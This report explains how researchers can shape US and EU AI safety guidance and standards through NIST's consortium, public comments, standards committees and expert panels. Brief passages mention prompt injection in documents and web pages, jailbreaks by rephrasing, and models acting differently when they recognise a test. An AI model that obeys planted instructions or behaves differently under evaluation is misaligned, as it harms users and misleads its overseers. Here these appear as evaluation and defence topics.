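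Members made some specific offers when they joined. Civic Hacker, a small software company, promised "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos", according to the statements NIST collected. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up, offered its experience in testing AI systems and mentioned its open-source toolkit for checking applications built on language models. California's Department of Technology offered to share what it had learned from writing criteria for state agencies deciding whether to use generative AI. MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, planned to work through its own AI safety group, then only a few months old. There is no public list of what each member delivered.

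An organization with enough people could join all five of the consortium's groups, but a nonprofit with only one researcher to spare would have had to choose among them. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, reported that people from one of its communities had joined all five.

### The six task groups

The task groups of 2026 have narrower jobs, and NIST has described each of them in a sentence or two.

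Two of the groups write text that could become a standard. One is preparing a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means checking whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. In its *Outline* of the draft, NIST invites reviewers to point out missing sections, check that the concepts fit together, and compare the approach with testing in particular industries. For example, a researcher who tests medical software could warn NIST that the draft uses "validation" differently from medical regulators.

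The AI Documentation Cards group writes templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests run on them. A researcher would propose fields, fill them in for a real model and report which ones they couldn't answer. The group can start from a draft standard NIST has published, which has templates for datasets and models. The draft also covers practical conflicts, such as the one between making documentation more informative and keeping it up to date. NIST lists only an outline for the TEVV standard, so a researcher probably has a better chance of influencing a standard's basic structure in the TEVV group. Either text can still change once a standards body takes it up.

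The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group supports a NIST program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which is meant to help organizations evaluate their AI systems and judge the good and bad effects of using them. Annotation means labeling data, so a researcher in this group would probably read records of people using an AI system and mark, for example, each piece of false medical advice. Several people would need to label the same records, because frequent disagreement would show that the label is too vague to measure anything.

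BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a program at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The consortium's BENGAL group will work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. Researchers could usefully contribute a test of whether hidden instructions in a document can make a model reveal secret information. This group serves a much more specific customer than the others, and some academics may object to working for an intelligence agency.

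The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group lists the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most. A researcher contributes problems to this list and might report, for example, that a model's score changes when the questions are reworded, or that the model seems to recognize a test and behave differently. The result would be a research agenda, and it will be hard to tell whether it has changed anybody's research.

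The Chemical and Biological Security group is the only one that NIST describes as a restart of an earlier group. It will "share insights" on ways to measure AI's effects on chemical and biological security, which does not necessarily commit it to producing a document. Biologists and chemists could contribute threat models or explain which laboratory steps a novice would find hard.

### What members presented in December 2024

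The consortium's first in-person members' meeting gives the best view of what the working groups have produced. Sources give two dates for the meeting, and 3 December is more likely than NIST's 7 December, which was a Saturday. NIST named three subjects on which members presented work.

One presentation covered a voluntary template for organizations to report how they had analyzed and managed the risks of generative AI. If companies all answered the same questions, outsiders could compare their answers much more easily than free-form safety reports, in which each company decides what to leave out.

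Another covered the evaluation of chemical and biological misuse. Members had reached conclusions about assessing what models can do, modeling threats and designing evaluations.

The remaining subject was safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models that a company runs on its own servers and offers as a service. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline published the following month, notes that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will often comply if somebody rephrases them, and that there are few ways to test whether a safeguard is good enough.

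NIST gave the topics of these findings but not the findings themselves, so outsiders cannot judge how good the work was.

### The generative AI profile

The generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) is one of NIST's best-known AI documents. It describes 12 risks, from invented facts to help with making weapons, and suggests what organizations can do about them. The profile could easily be mistaken for the consortium's work because it came out in July 2024, when the consortium already had a working group on the same subject.

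In the acknowledgments of the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST thanks the Generative AI Public Working Group, along with named staff and guest researchers. It mentions the consortium only in a general note about NIST's AI work. NIST also thanked the public working group in the earlier draft.

NIST started the public working group in June 2023, before the consortium began work in January 2024. The group was open to the public and required no contract. It concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. NIST explains in the profile that its suggested actions mostly address these topics because the group focused on them, so the group's work shaped what the profile covers.

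Consortium members may have contributed too, since NIST thanked "the community" in general and many organizations probably took part in both groups. But the consortium's one documented connection with the profile came after NIST had finished it. In December 2024, a little over four months after the profile came out, members presented a reporting template for organizations using it.

### From a biosecurity paper to a NIST appendix

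Chemical and biological risk offers a clearer path from research to official text, although much of the path lies outside the consortium.

In July 2024, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that evaluations of AI models should prioritize the biological capabilities that could do the most damage. Five of the seven authors worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two at Carnegie Mellon University. The same month, NIST's AI center published the first draft of its guideline on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm.

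The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) sent NIST comments on the draft that September. It made four requests, each of which can be compared with NIST's second draft of January 2025.

| What the center asked for | What the second draft contained |
|---|---|
| Count AI models built for biology as dual-use foundation models | A scope based on the executive order's definition, with many smaller specialist models left out |
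| Add a section on biological models, or mark where the advice applies differently to them | A long new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, mostly about general models that act as laboratory assistants |
| Give priority to high-consequence biological risks | Particular attention to agents that spread and to those with no reliable medical countermeasure |
| Cover accidental misuse, or say clearly in the title and text that the guideline covers only deliberate misuse | A clear limit to deliberate misuse in the text, but not in the title |

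In its comments on the second draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) specifically praised the "extensive addition" of the appendix. But NIST had received feedback from more than 70 experts, and others may have asked for the same thing.

The consortium's chemical and biological group may also have helped. Its members presented their conclusions a month before the draft appeared, and the appendix covers the same three subjects: threats, capabilities and evaluation methods. But any document on this problem would be likely to cover those subjects, and NIST does not credit the group in the appendix's introduction. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, asked NIST to take the guideline to a consortium task force so that members could give "additional input". The request suggests that no consortium group was in charge of the draft, though "additional"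 could mean that members had already advised on it.

The appendix is a good example of how expert knowledge becomes usable advice, whoever supplied the material. NIST first describes three kinds of attacker outside government who might misuse a model: an organized violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A developer then asks what is stopping each of them. The obstacle might be technical, such as not knowing how to rescue a failed experiment, or it might be a lack of equipment or fear of being caught. A model that explains laboratory technique may help the untrained attacker a great deal but the scientist very little.

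The next step is to measure how much the model helps. NIST suggests having volunteers make a harmless virus that poses technical problems similar to those of a dangerous one, since asking them to make a dangerous one would be irresponsible. Some volunteers use the model and others do not, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

NIST advises researchers running these studies to give participants time to get used to the model and several attempts at each task, because people usually improve a lot after their first failures. It also advises looking closely at the best performers. Suppose a model lets five participants complete a task that was previously beyond them but makes almost no difference to the other 95. The average would barely move, but a security agency would worry about those five.

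Specific findings are useful to a standards agency because developers can act on them. If an experiment shows that novices do much better on the third attempt, NIST can tell developers to allow at least three attempts. A paper that concludes only that AI may increase biological risk gives NIST very little to put in a guideline.

The Johns Hopkins comments were also practical. They addressed a specific document while NIST was revising it, and two of the four requests gave NIST a choice between a large change and a smaller one. NIST could put the biology in an appendix without rewriting the main guideline. The request to widen the definition was probably harder to grant, because the definition came from an executive order that NIST could not amend.

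### A product that NIST credits to members

An AI agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to take actions, such as searching the web or running code. In January 2025, NIST and its AI center held a consortium workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify those tools. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, nobody had yet tried to classify them comprehensively.

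The participants proposed seven ways to sort tools: by what they do, what they can access, how much harm they could cause, how reliable they are, what form they take, how easily someone can monitor them, or how much freedom the agent has in using them. They did not choose between these, and some thought combining several would work best.

NIST developed two of the approaches and published them in August 2025. One classification divides tools by purpose. Some tools, such as search engines, let a model perceive its surroundings. Others, such as a calculator or a memory, help it reason, and a third group lets it act, for example by making phone calls or moving a robotic arm.

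The other classification groups agents by whether they can only read information, make limited changes or make changes freely, and by whether they work in an environment that their users trust. A system that looks up answers in a company's own files has read-only access to trusted material. A research agent on the open internet also only reads, but an attacker may have planted instructions on a web page. The riskiest agents are those that control a computer and visit untrusted sites, because they can pick up malicious instructions and carry them out.

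NIST wrote that the consortium had "contributed valuable expertise to shape these taxonomies", which means that some of its members' ideas went into the text. NIST does not say who suggested what, so a researcher who proposed sorting tools by access could not prove it from the published document.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the classification as joint work by NIST's AI center and the consortium. The citation is a modest sign of influence on other researchers, but it doesn't show that any company has built a safer agent because of the classification.

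This was probably easier to publish than the chemical and biological findings because the workshop dealt with no secrets, there were no test results to combine, and the participants didn't have to agree. Even so, the short web page was published about seven months after the workshop.

### Testing that takes place elsewhere

Researchers who join the consortium are unlikely to examine unreleased models through it, because the 2023 agreement excluded security-sensitive tests of specific models from the consortium's work. NIST's AI center arranges those tests under separate agreements.

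In March 2026, NIST (2026) reported such agreements with three leading AI companies. The agreements give the center privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the companies' usual terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards. The center shares its results with the companies in confidence.

Some outside researchers have their own agreements with the center. NIST's examples include METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. These agreements can give the center access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions. An organization can have such an agreement and still belong to the consortium. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* describes the nonprofit as a consortium member that is building tests of whether language models make biological misuse easier. For a laboratory with a strong private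 test, a direct agreement may be more useful than joining a task group.

NIST also pays for some of this work. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced in October 2025 that the center had chosen it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks for up to $3 million. Consortium members have to cover their own costs, so a university asked to build a large benchmark as a member could reasonably ask whether the center would pay a contractor for the same thing.

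The TRAINS taskforce, which only government agencies can join, does the most sensitive work. The center set it up in November 2024 with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agencies develop tests together, assess risks, and look for weaknesses in models by attacking them.

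One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute its findings to national-security officials. A biologist in the consortium could therefore help work out what makes a good test and never learn how a model did on it. Withholding the results is reasonable because an attacker might use them to choose a model, but the biologist may then not find out if the test has a flaw.

### What members say about the consortium

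When the consortium began, AI safety researchers hoped that it would improve the science of testing. In a statement that NIST posted, Elizabeth Barnes of METR said she was "very excited" to help advance "AI evaluation science as a field and practice". Apollo Research, which also evaluates advanced models, looked forward to NIST's work on evaluation standards. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted the United States to keep its lead in developing AI standards.

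These people knew the subject well, and their hopes were probably sincere. But all three organizations work on measuring AI safety, so they had reason to welcome a government program that would make such measurement more important. Their statements are good evidence of why researchers joined, but these people wrote them before the groups had produced anything, so the statements can't show what the consortium achieved.

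After nearly a year of work, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a consultant at the auditing company BABL AI, was "in awe" of the "phenomenal work" of NIST's staff, according to an announcement by Werner after the December 2024 meeting. Blili-Hamelin also praised the consortium as a "persistent space" where outside organizations could work together. Unlike a public comment period, which ends after a few weeks or months, a standing group lets researchers return to a problem and get to know the staff who write the guidelines.

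This is still an employee's praise on the employer's own website. BABL AI audits AI systems and stands to gain if NIST's guidelines lead more companies to buy audits. Blili-Hamelin did not describe any advice that NIST accepted, or any disagreement and how it ended.

SIIA's request to send the misuse guideline to a consortium task force is useful evidence because it was not written as publicity. SIIA evidently thought members had more to offer on the draft than NIST had asked of them. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted the guideline to focus less on developers alone and more on the other businesses that deploy and use AI, which would suit some software companies.

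Detailed criticism from inside the consortium is hard to find. The 2026 speech rules, which require members to get NIST's clearance before publishing an opinion article, may explain the lack of recent examples, but they cannot explain the earlier silence. Perhaps members saw little to complain about, or did not want to annoy an agency they hoped to work with again. Many may also not have done enough in the groups to have much to say.

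### Activity since August 2026

NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. By early December, none of the six task groups appeared to have published anything.

On 7 August, NIST itself released a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and it took comments until 6 October. The draft covers how to choose evaluation methods for different uses of AI, a subject close to the TEVV group's work. The consortium's groups are unlikely to have written it, because they were due to restart in August.

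The task groups may still be working, although they have published nothing for four months. The first round of work began in January 2024, members presented findings that December, and the classification of agent tools appeared in August 2025, about 19 months after the start. The groups could be meeting every week without outsiders knowing, because NIST does not routinely publish their agendas and members may not describe the meetings. A laboratory considering applying could ask NIST's consortium manager which groups have met since August, what each is writing and when it expects to finish.

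## How comments and drafts become guidelines and standards

Researchers can comment on NIST's drafts even if their employer doesn't belong to the NIST consortium or they have no employer. After the comment period, NIST revises the text and publishes another draft or a final version. NIST intends to then give some of its AI documents to a standards body, where a committee will rework them and vote on the result.

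### A draft that is open for comment

On 24 November 2026, NIST published the initial draft of SP 2400-801, its guideline on measuring uplift. Anyone can comment until 22 February 2027. This 90-day comment period is long by NIST's standards. NIST allowed 45 days for its first draft on the misuse of AI models in 2024, and NIST (2026) is allowing 39 days, until 18 December, for a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems.

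A commenter signs no contract, pays no fee and can publish the comment the same day, whereas a consortium member needs NIST's clearance for an opinion article. But a commenter doesn't get to meet the staff who write the guideline, and may have no chance to explain the comment if the staff misunderstand it.

One person can write a comment alone. A research fellow commented on the misuse draft in a personal capacity, and the Mercatus Center (2024), a research center at George Mason University, posted the comment. Consortium members also comment publicly. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) belonged to one of the consortium's working groups when Schuett and four colleagues commented on the same draft.

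A federal agency normally has to respond to significant comments when it writes a binding regulation, but NIST's guidelines are not binding, so it does not have to respond to comments on them. The best way to find out what comments achieve is therefore to compare successive drafts.

### What changed in the misuse guideline

Readers can compare comments on NIST AI 800-1, the guideline on misuse, with the changes NIST made to it, because NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and several commenters posted their comments online. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five main changes between the drafts but does not link any of them to a particular comment.

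One change concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a search engine already gives someone the instructions for an attack, a model that repeats them adds little risk. In the first draft, NIST told developers to compare a model's help with other tools available to an attacker, but only in one recommendation. In the second, NIST put marginal risk into the statement of scope, so it applies to the whole document.

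At least three groups had asked for something like this: the software industry association SIIA, the think tank TechFreedom and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development. The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". That may be true, but it is hard to say how much credit any one group deserves. As the AI Alliance pointed out, another Commerce Department agency had already adopted the marginal-risk standard in a July 2024 report, and NIST might have followed that agency without any comments.

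NIST also extended the guideline to more of the AI supply chain. The first draft mentioned cloud companies, businesses that adapt models and outside auditors, but NIST said they were "not the focus of this document". The second draft adds a section with advice for eight groups, from the companies that supply computing power to members of the public. Abbate and Lekas had complained about the narrow focus on behalf of SIIA. GovAI researchers Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues had asked for more on companies that build on others' models and on companies that supply computing power.

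A smaller change is better evidence that a comment mattered. The GovAI researchers wanted the advice on preventing model theft to mention physical security, such as locked server rooms, as well as cybersecurity. NIST changed "security practices" in its original recommendation to "information security and physical security practices". Someone else may have made the same suggestion, but this change matches the comment much more specifically than a general turn toward marginal risk does.

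### A comment that was half accepted

NIST's revision of its advice on risk thresholds shows how a comment can contribute to a result its authors didn't quite want.

In the first draft, NIST advised each developer to decide how much misuse risk was unacceptable and to set a threshold for each kind of attack. The developer would then release a model only if the estimated risk was low enough.

The GovAI researchers objected that risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle such a decision. They preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. For example, a developer might choose a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and require stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores above it. Risk thresholds would still help the developer choose the score.

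In the second draft, NIST replaced the practice with mapping "anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations". This links capabilities to safeguards, as the researchers wanted, but NIST doesn't tell developers to set a threshold of either kind. NIST still mentions a company's "risk tolerance" in several places, but doesn't advise the company to decide on it in advance.

Another group then asked NIST to reverse part of the change. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, recommended in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure a model's risk. The order matters because a company that sees the results first may be tempted to choose a limit that its new model meets.

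NIST also weakened some advice without listing this among its main changes. The first draft told developers to rely on outside experts, "meaningfully independent" of the company, to attack a model's safeguards. In the second draft, independence is only one of several factors to consider when choosing the team. The first draft also advised a developer that couldn't manage a model's risk to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel the release, but NIST removed "canceled" from that passage. It also deleted a recommendation that developers share information with independent people who could publicly disclose failings.

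### What NIST did not accept

Several requests had no clear effect on the main practices in the second draft.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Have developers of the most capable models write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release | GovAI researchers | No safety case, but advice to give evidence that planned safeguards are adequate |
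| Monitor what AI agents do to their surroundings, as well as what they write | GovAI researchers | No such advice |
| Report near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but didn't | GovAI researchers | Reports of misuse only |
| State which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones | TechFreedom | More advice relevant to open models, but no such division |
| Treat bias and invented facts as misuse risks | EPIC | Scope still limited to deliberate misuse |

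NIST expressly left bias and invented facts out of the first draft of its guideline. EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, argued that the guideline should cover them because they can make a model more vulnerable to attacks and theft, which would bring them within its subject. The second draft no longer lists them as exclusions, but it doesn't cover them either.

Researchers who worry about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have had the same difficulty. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the focus on misuse but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. The second draft still excludes accidental harm. The Center for AI Policy later asked for a separate document on these risks, which is probably more realistic because NIST wouldn't have to change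 the subject of a half-written guideline.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guideline five days after the second draft came out. Comments on that draft closed on 15 March 2025, and in late November 2026 NIST still listed no final version among its AI center's announcements. The commenters who got their ideas into the draft may therefore have changed a document that NIST will never finish, although developers can still read and use it.

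### Writing a useful comment

The GovAI comment is a good model, mainly because its appendix is a table of 17 proposed changes, each with the relevant section, any existing text, the new wording and a reason. A NIST employee can read one row and know exactly what to change. NIST does not seem to have copied any of the proposed sentences word for word into its practices, but exact wording still makes it clear what the commenter wants.

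Supplying replacement text also makes mistakes more dangerous. In the body of their comment, the researchers asked for stricter practices for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but in the table they accidentally wrote "less than". If NIST had copied the sentence from the table, the guideline would have defined the most capable models as those trained with the least computing power. Somebody who didn't write the replacement text should check it before it goes in.

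A comment can address only part of a draft. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) covers only threat profiles, risk thresholds and programs that pay people to find flaws. A researcher with two free days would do better to write one page on something they have studied than to review the whole draft. It also helps to offer a smaller change in case NIST rejects the larger one, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did in its comment on biological risks.

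SP 2400-801 gives researchers a chance to apply this. Suppose a laboratory that has run uplift studies finds that the draft recommends "enough participants" without giving a number. Calculating how many are needed would be more useful than commenting that sample size is important, which NIST's staff already know.

Suppose a model enables 5% of novices to complete a task that none of them could do before. The probability that a study of 20 randomly chosen novices includes nobody from that 5% is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A developer who saw no successes in such a study might conclude that the model was harmless. Reducing the probability below 5% requires at least 59 participants, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

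The laboratory could then name the section and propose a sentence: "A study with no successes can rule out a 5% success rate, at 95% confidence, only if it has at least 59 participants." It could attach the calculation and its own data, and suggest putting the number in an appendix if NIST doesn't want it in the main text. It should leave out anything secret, since NIST warned commenters on the misuse guideline that it might have to release their comments under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST sometimes provides a comment template, and it encouraged people to use one for a draft security handbook (NIST, 2026).

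### From an outline to a zero draft

NIST also uses outside comments to write its zero drafts. It started doing this because people kept telling it that AI standards were needed quickly and required expertise from many people who don't usually work on standards. These demands conflict because a larger, less experienced group normally takes longer to agree.

NIST first proposes topics and asks which to pursue. It proposed four and chose two, documentation and TEVV. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it, perhaps several times. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz says suggestions come from emails, which anyone can send, from listening sessions hosted by other organizations, from a working group of federal agencies, and from the NIST consortium, which has a task group on the TEVV draft. NIST may acknowledge significant contributions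 in the final document, which is more credit than most commenters get.

| Stage | Documentation draft | TEVV draft |
|---|---|---|
| Topic chosen | Done | Done |
| Outline published | Done | Done |
| Full draft published | July 2026 | Still an outline at the end of July 2026 |
| Comments on the full draft | Closed 16 September 2026 | To follow |
| Revision | Next version may be the last | To follow |
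| Submission to a standards body | Planned | Planned |

The documentation draft is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains the full text. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes the draft as the first document the project has released (*NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). Schlenoff (2026) counted two released zero drafts in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*, probably including the TEVV outline.

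NIST announced the project in March 2025, and its first full draft took about 16 months, which is slow for a project meant to speed up standards. The project could still save time overall if the draft leaves a committee with less to argue about, but nobody can tell until a committee has received one.

Suppose a researcher emails NIST to propose that a dataset's documentation report how often its labelers disagreed. NIST likes the idea and lists the disagreement rate among the fields a developer "should" fill in. The standards committee then takes up the draft, and a company's expert objects that firms often buy labeled data and don't know the rate. The committee compromises by moving the rate to the fields a developer "could" fill in. The researcher's idea is still in the standard, but most companies will probably leave the field blank.

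NIST expects the text to change after submission. Researchers can influence those changes only by joining the committee or persuading someone already on it.

### How an international committee works

NIST's project page does not name the body that will receive the drafts. An obvious candidate is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the international standards organizations ISO and IEC set up in 2017.

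Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body. A researcher therefore usually starts by joining a national committee, which discusses the country's position and can nominate people to the international working groups that write the text. Researchers in these groups argue as individual experts, but only countries vote.

A new project begins with a proposal. Countries vote on whether to accept it, and enough of them must also promise to supply experts. A good zero draft could help most at this stage, because countries can see what they are being asked to support. A working group then develops the text and sends it to the national bodies for comment. Their standard form has columns for the clause, the comment and the proposed change, much like the table in the GovAI submission, plus a column for the committee's response. This gives experts more feedback than NIST does,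 because they can usually find out what the committee decided about a suggestion that failed.

The committee tries to reach consensus before a formal ballot. Not counting abstentions, a draft international standard then passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favor would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft would still fail because the ten votes against would be a third of the total. It needs 23 votes in favor, so eight countries can block it. An expert who persuades only their own national committee has won one vote out of 30, so much of the work is convincing experts from other countries before the ballot.

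### Why a European standard carries legal weight

Like other standards, a European harmonised standard is voluntary, but following one has a legal effect.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of these requirements are general. For instance, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. The European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in the detail, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting most of them.

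Once such a standard is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that the company's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but that is riskier and usually more expensive. A sentence that an expert gets into a harmonised standard may therefore affect companies across the EU, even though no legislator wrote it. (Providers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice instead while they wait for standards of their own.)

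JTC 21 also works through national delegations, although its voting rules give large countries more weight. It can adopt international standards from SC 42, but only where they do what the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, helps an organization manage its own risks and objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 has therefore been writing its own standard on quality management.

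The European standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first, on quality management, only reached public consultation that October. That month, CEN and CENELEC approved emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if countries supported it in the earlier one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, partly because companies had no standards to follow. A standard finished on the new schedule still gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

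The emergency measures may be necessary, but they are bad for outsiders. An academic who joins late has little chance of getting into a small drafting group, and skipping a vote removes one of the last opportunities to object.

### The time, money and skill it takes

Commenting on a draft can take a day or two, though the GovAI comment had five authors and runs to more than 20 pages. Standards work takes much longer. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months for a project, and an expert who misses several meetings may find that the group has already settled the question they cared about.

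Neither ISO nor the European organizations pay experts for this work. Some national bodies also charge a fee to join their committees, and travel to international meetings can cost more than the fee. A large company can treat these as business expenses, since a favorable standard may save it far more. A university researcher has to cover them from a grant, and gets little academic credit because published standards don't normally list their authors. The EU gives some funding to organizations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standards work. These organizations can attend meetings and propose text at the European level but cannot vote.

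Writing standards also takes different skills from research. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so a dispute over one verb can matter more than a page of explanation. An expert has to write requirements that an auditor can check. "The system shall be robust" fails this test because two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a system meets it. "The provider shall record the system's error rate in each setting where it is intended to be used" is much better because an auditor can ask to see the records.

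A newcomer can learn these conventions, but probably not in the last month of a project. A researcher who wants to influence the TEVV standard without spending years on a committee should send comments to NIST while the text is still an outline.

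## Panels of individually appointed experts

A government or international body chooses the members of an expert panel by name, whereas a university that joins the NIST consortium decides which of its researchers to put forward. Most panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they speak for themselves and cannot send a colleague to a meeting in their place. Others represent a constituency, such as small businesses or civil society groups.

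Panelists give advice or assess evidence that others have produced, whereas members of the consortium develop test methods and templates. Conveners rarely have to do anything with the result. The EU's scientific panel is a partial exception, because it can send the responsible office a formal warning about an AI model, and the office must process that warning within two weeks.

### The US National AI Advisory Committee

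Congress required a national committee on AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Commerce Department set it up, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members from companies, universities, nonprofits and civil society. They advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office. The subjects NIST lists for their advice include the state of AI science, the workforce, international cooperation, and accountability and legal rights. NIST also provides management support.

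The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) meets in public, as the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) normally requires, and had held 22 meetings by September 2024. Its members vote on its reports, so they control the text. But NAIAC's page on a White House website, *National AI Advisory Committee*, describes some of these documents as "non-decisional", and no agency has to follow them or explain why it hasn't. A later version of the page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), shows that by January 2025 the committee had published findings on AI safety and recommended public summary reports on the use of high-risk AI.

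On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump took office, the committee approved a draft report advising the new administration on ten areas. One aim was to start a dialogue with the administration's AI leaders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

It is unclear whether the committee was still working at the end of 2026. The administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by that July, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). A statute requires this committee, so abolishing it without Congress would be hard, but an administration can leave seats empty or call no meetings. In January 2026 the House Science Committee was considering reauthorizing the Act, which would let Congress revive or drop the advisory committee.

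### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Researchers applied directly, responding to the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) with a CV, up to two pages on what they could contribute, and a declaration of interests. They needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models or measuring the computing power used to train them.

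Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). At least four-fifths had to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. That left up to 12 places for people from elsewhere. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 of them, including Jassi Pannu, lead author of the 2024 paper on biological risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

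The conflict-of-interest rules bar employees of AI providers from membership, so a professor who takes a job at OpenAI has to give up the seat. The declaration of interests covers the past five years of jobs, consulting and research funding, as well as current investments and relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission publishes the declarations.

The rules also restrict contracts with AI providers. This may be awkward for people who test unreleased models, since developers usually want them to sign an agreement first. The call for applications ruled out any contractual relationship between a candidate and a provider, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), on which the call was based, can be read as covering only relationships that could affect independence. A researcher with a confidentiality agreement should probably ask whether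 it disqualifies them before applying.

Members serve for two years and may serve again. The Commission pays them only when it has appointed them to write or contribute to something the AI Office requested. Attending meetings and commenting on drafts is unpaid, though members can claim travel costs and sometimes living expenses.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of AI companies. The Commission selects the members and, after consulting the chair, decides who writes each piece of requested advice. The AI Office helps provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. But members can start work on their own initiative, and the secretariat must publish their opinions unless these would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union".

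### What happens after a qualified alert

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one to the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its provider

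The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also decide that a smaller model is equally capable.

Suppose that, in 2027, panel members see good evidence that a newly released model helps novices make a dangerous virus. They can write an alert without proving that anybody has used the model that way. The alert describes the facts, gives their reasons and names the provider's point of contact. A majority of the whole panel must approve it, so a 60-member panel needs 31 votes in favor, and missing the vote has the same effect as voting against.

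The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert. Processing can take longer if the office asks for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has supplied it. The office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its enforcement powers. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model or request changes. It would also appoint three panel members to advise on the measures. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

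The AI Office therefore has to make a decision, but it doesn't have to investigate, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's introduction suggests that alerts do lead to action, since they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (*Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), but recitals explain a law and don't create duties of their own.

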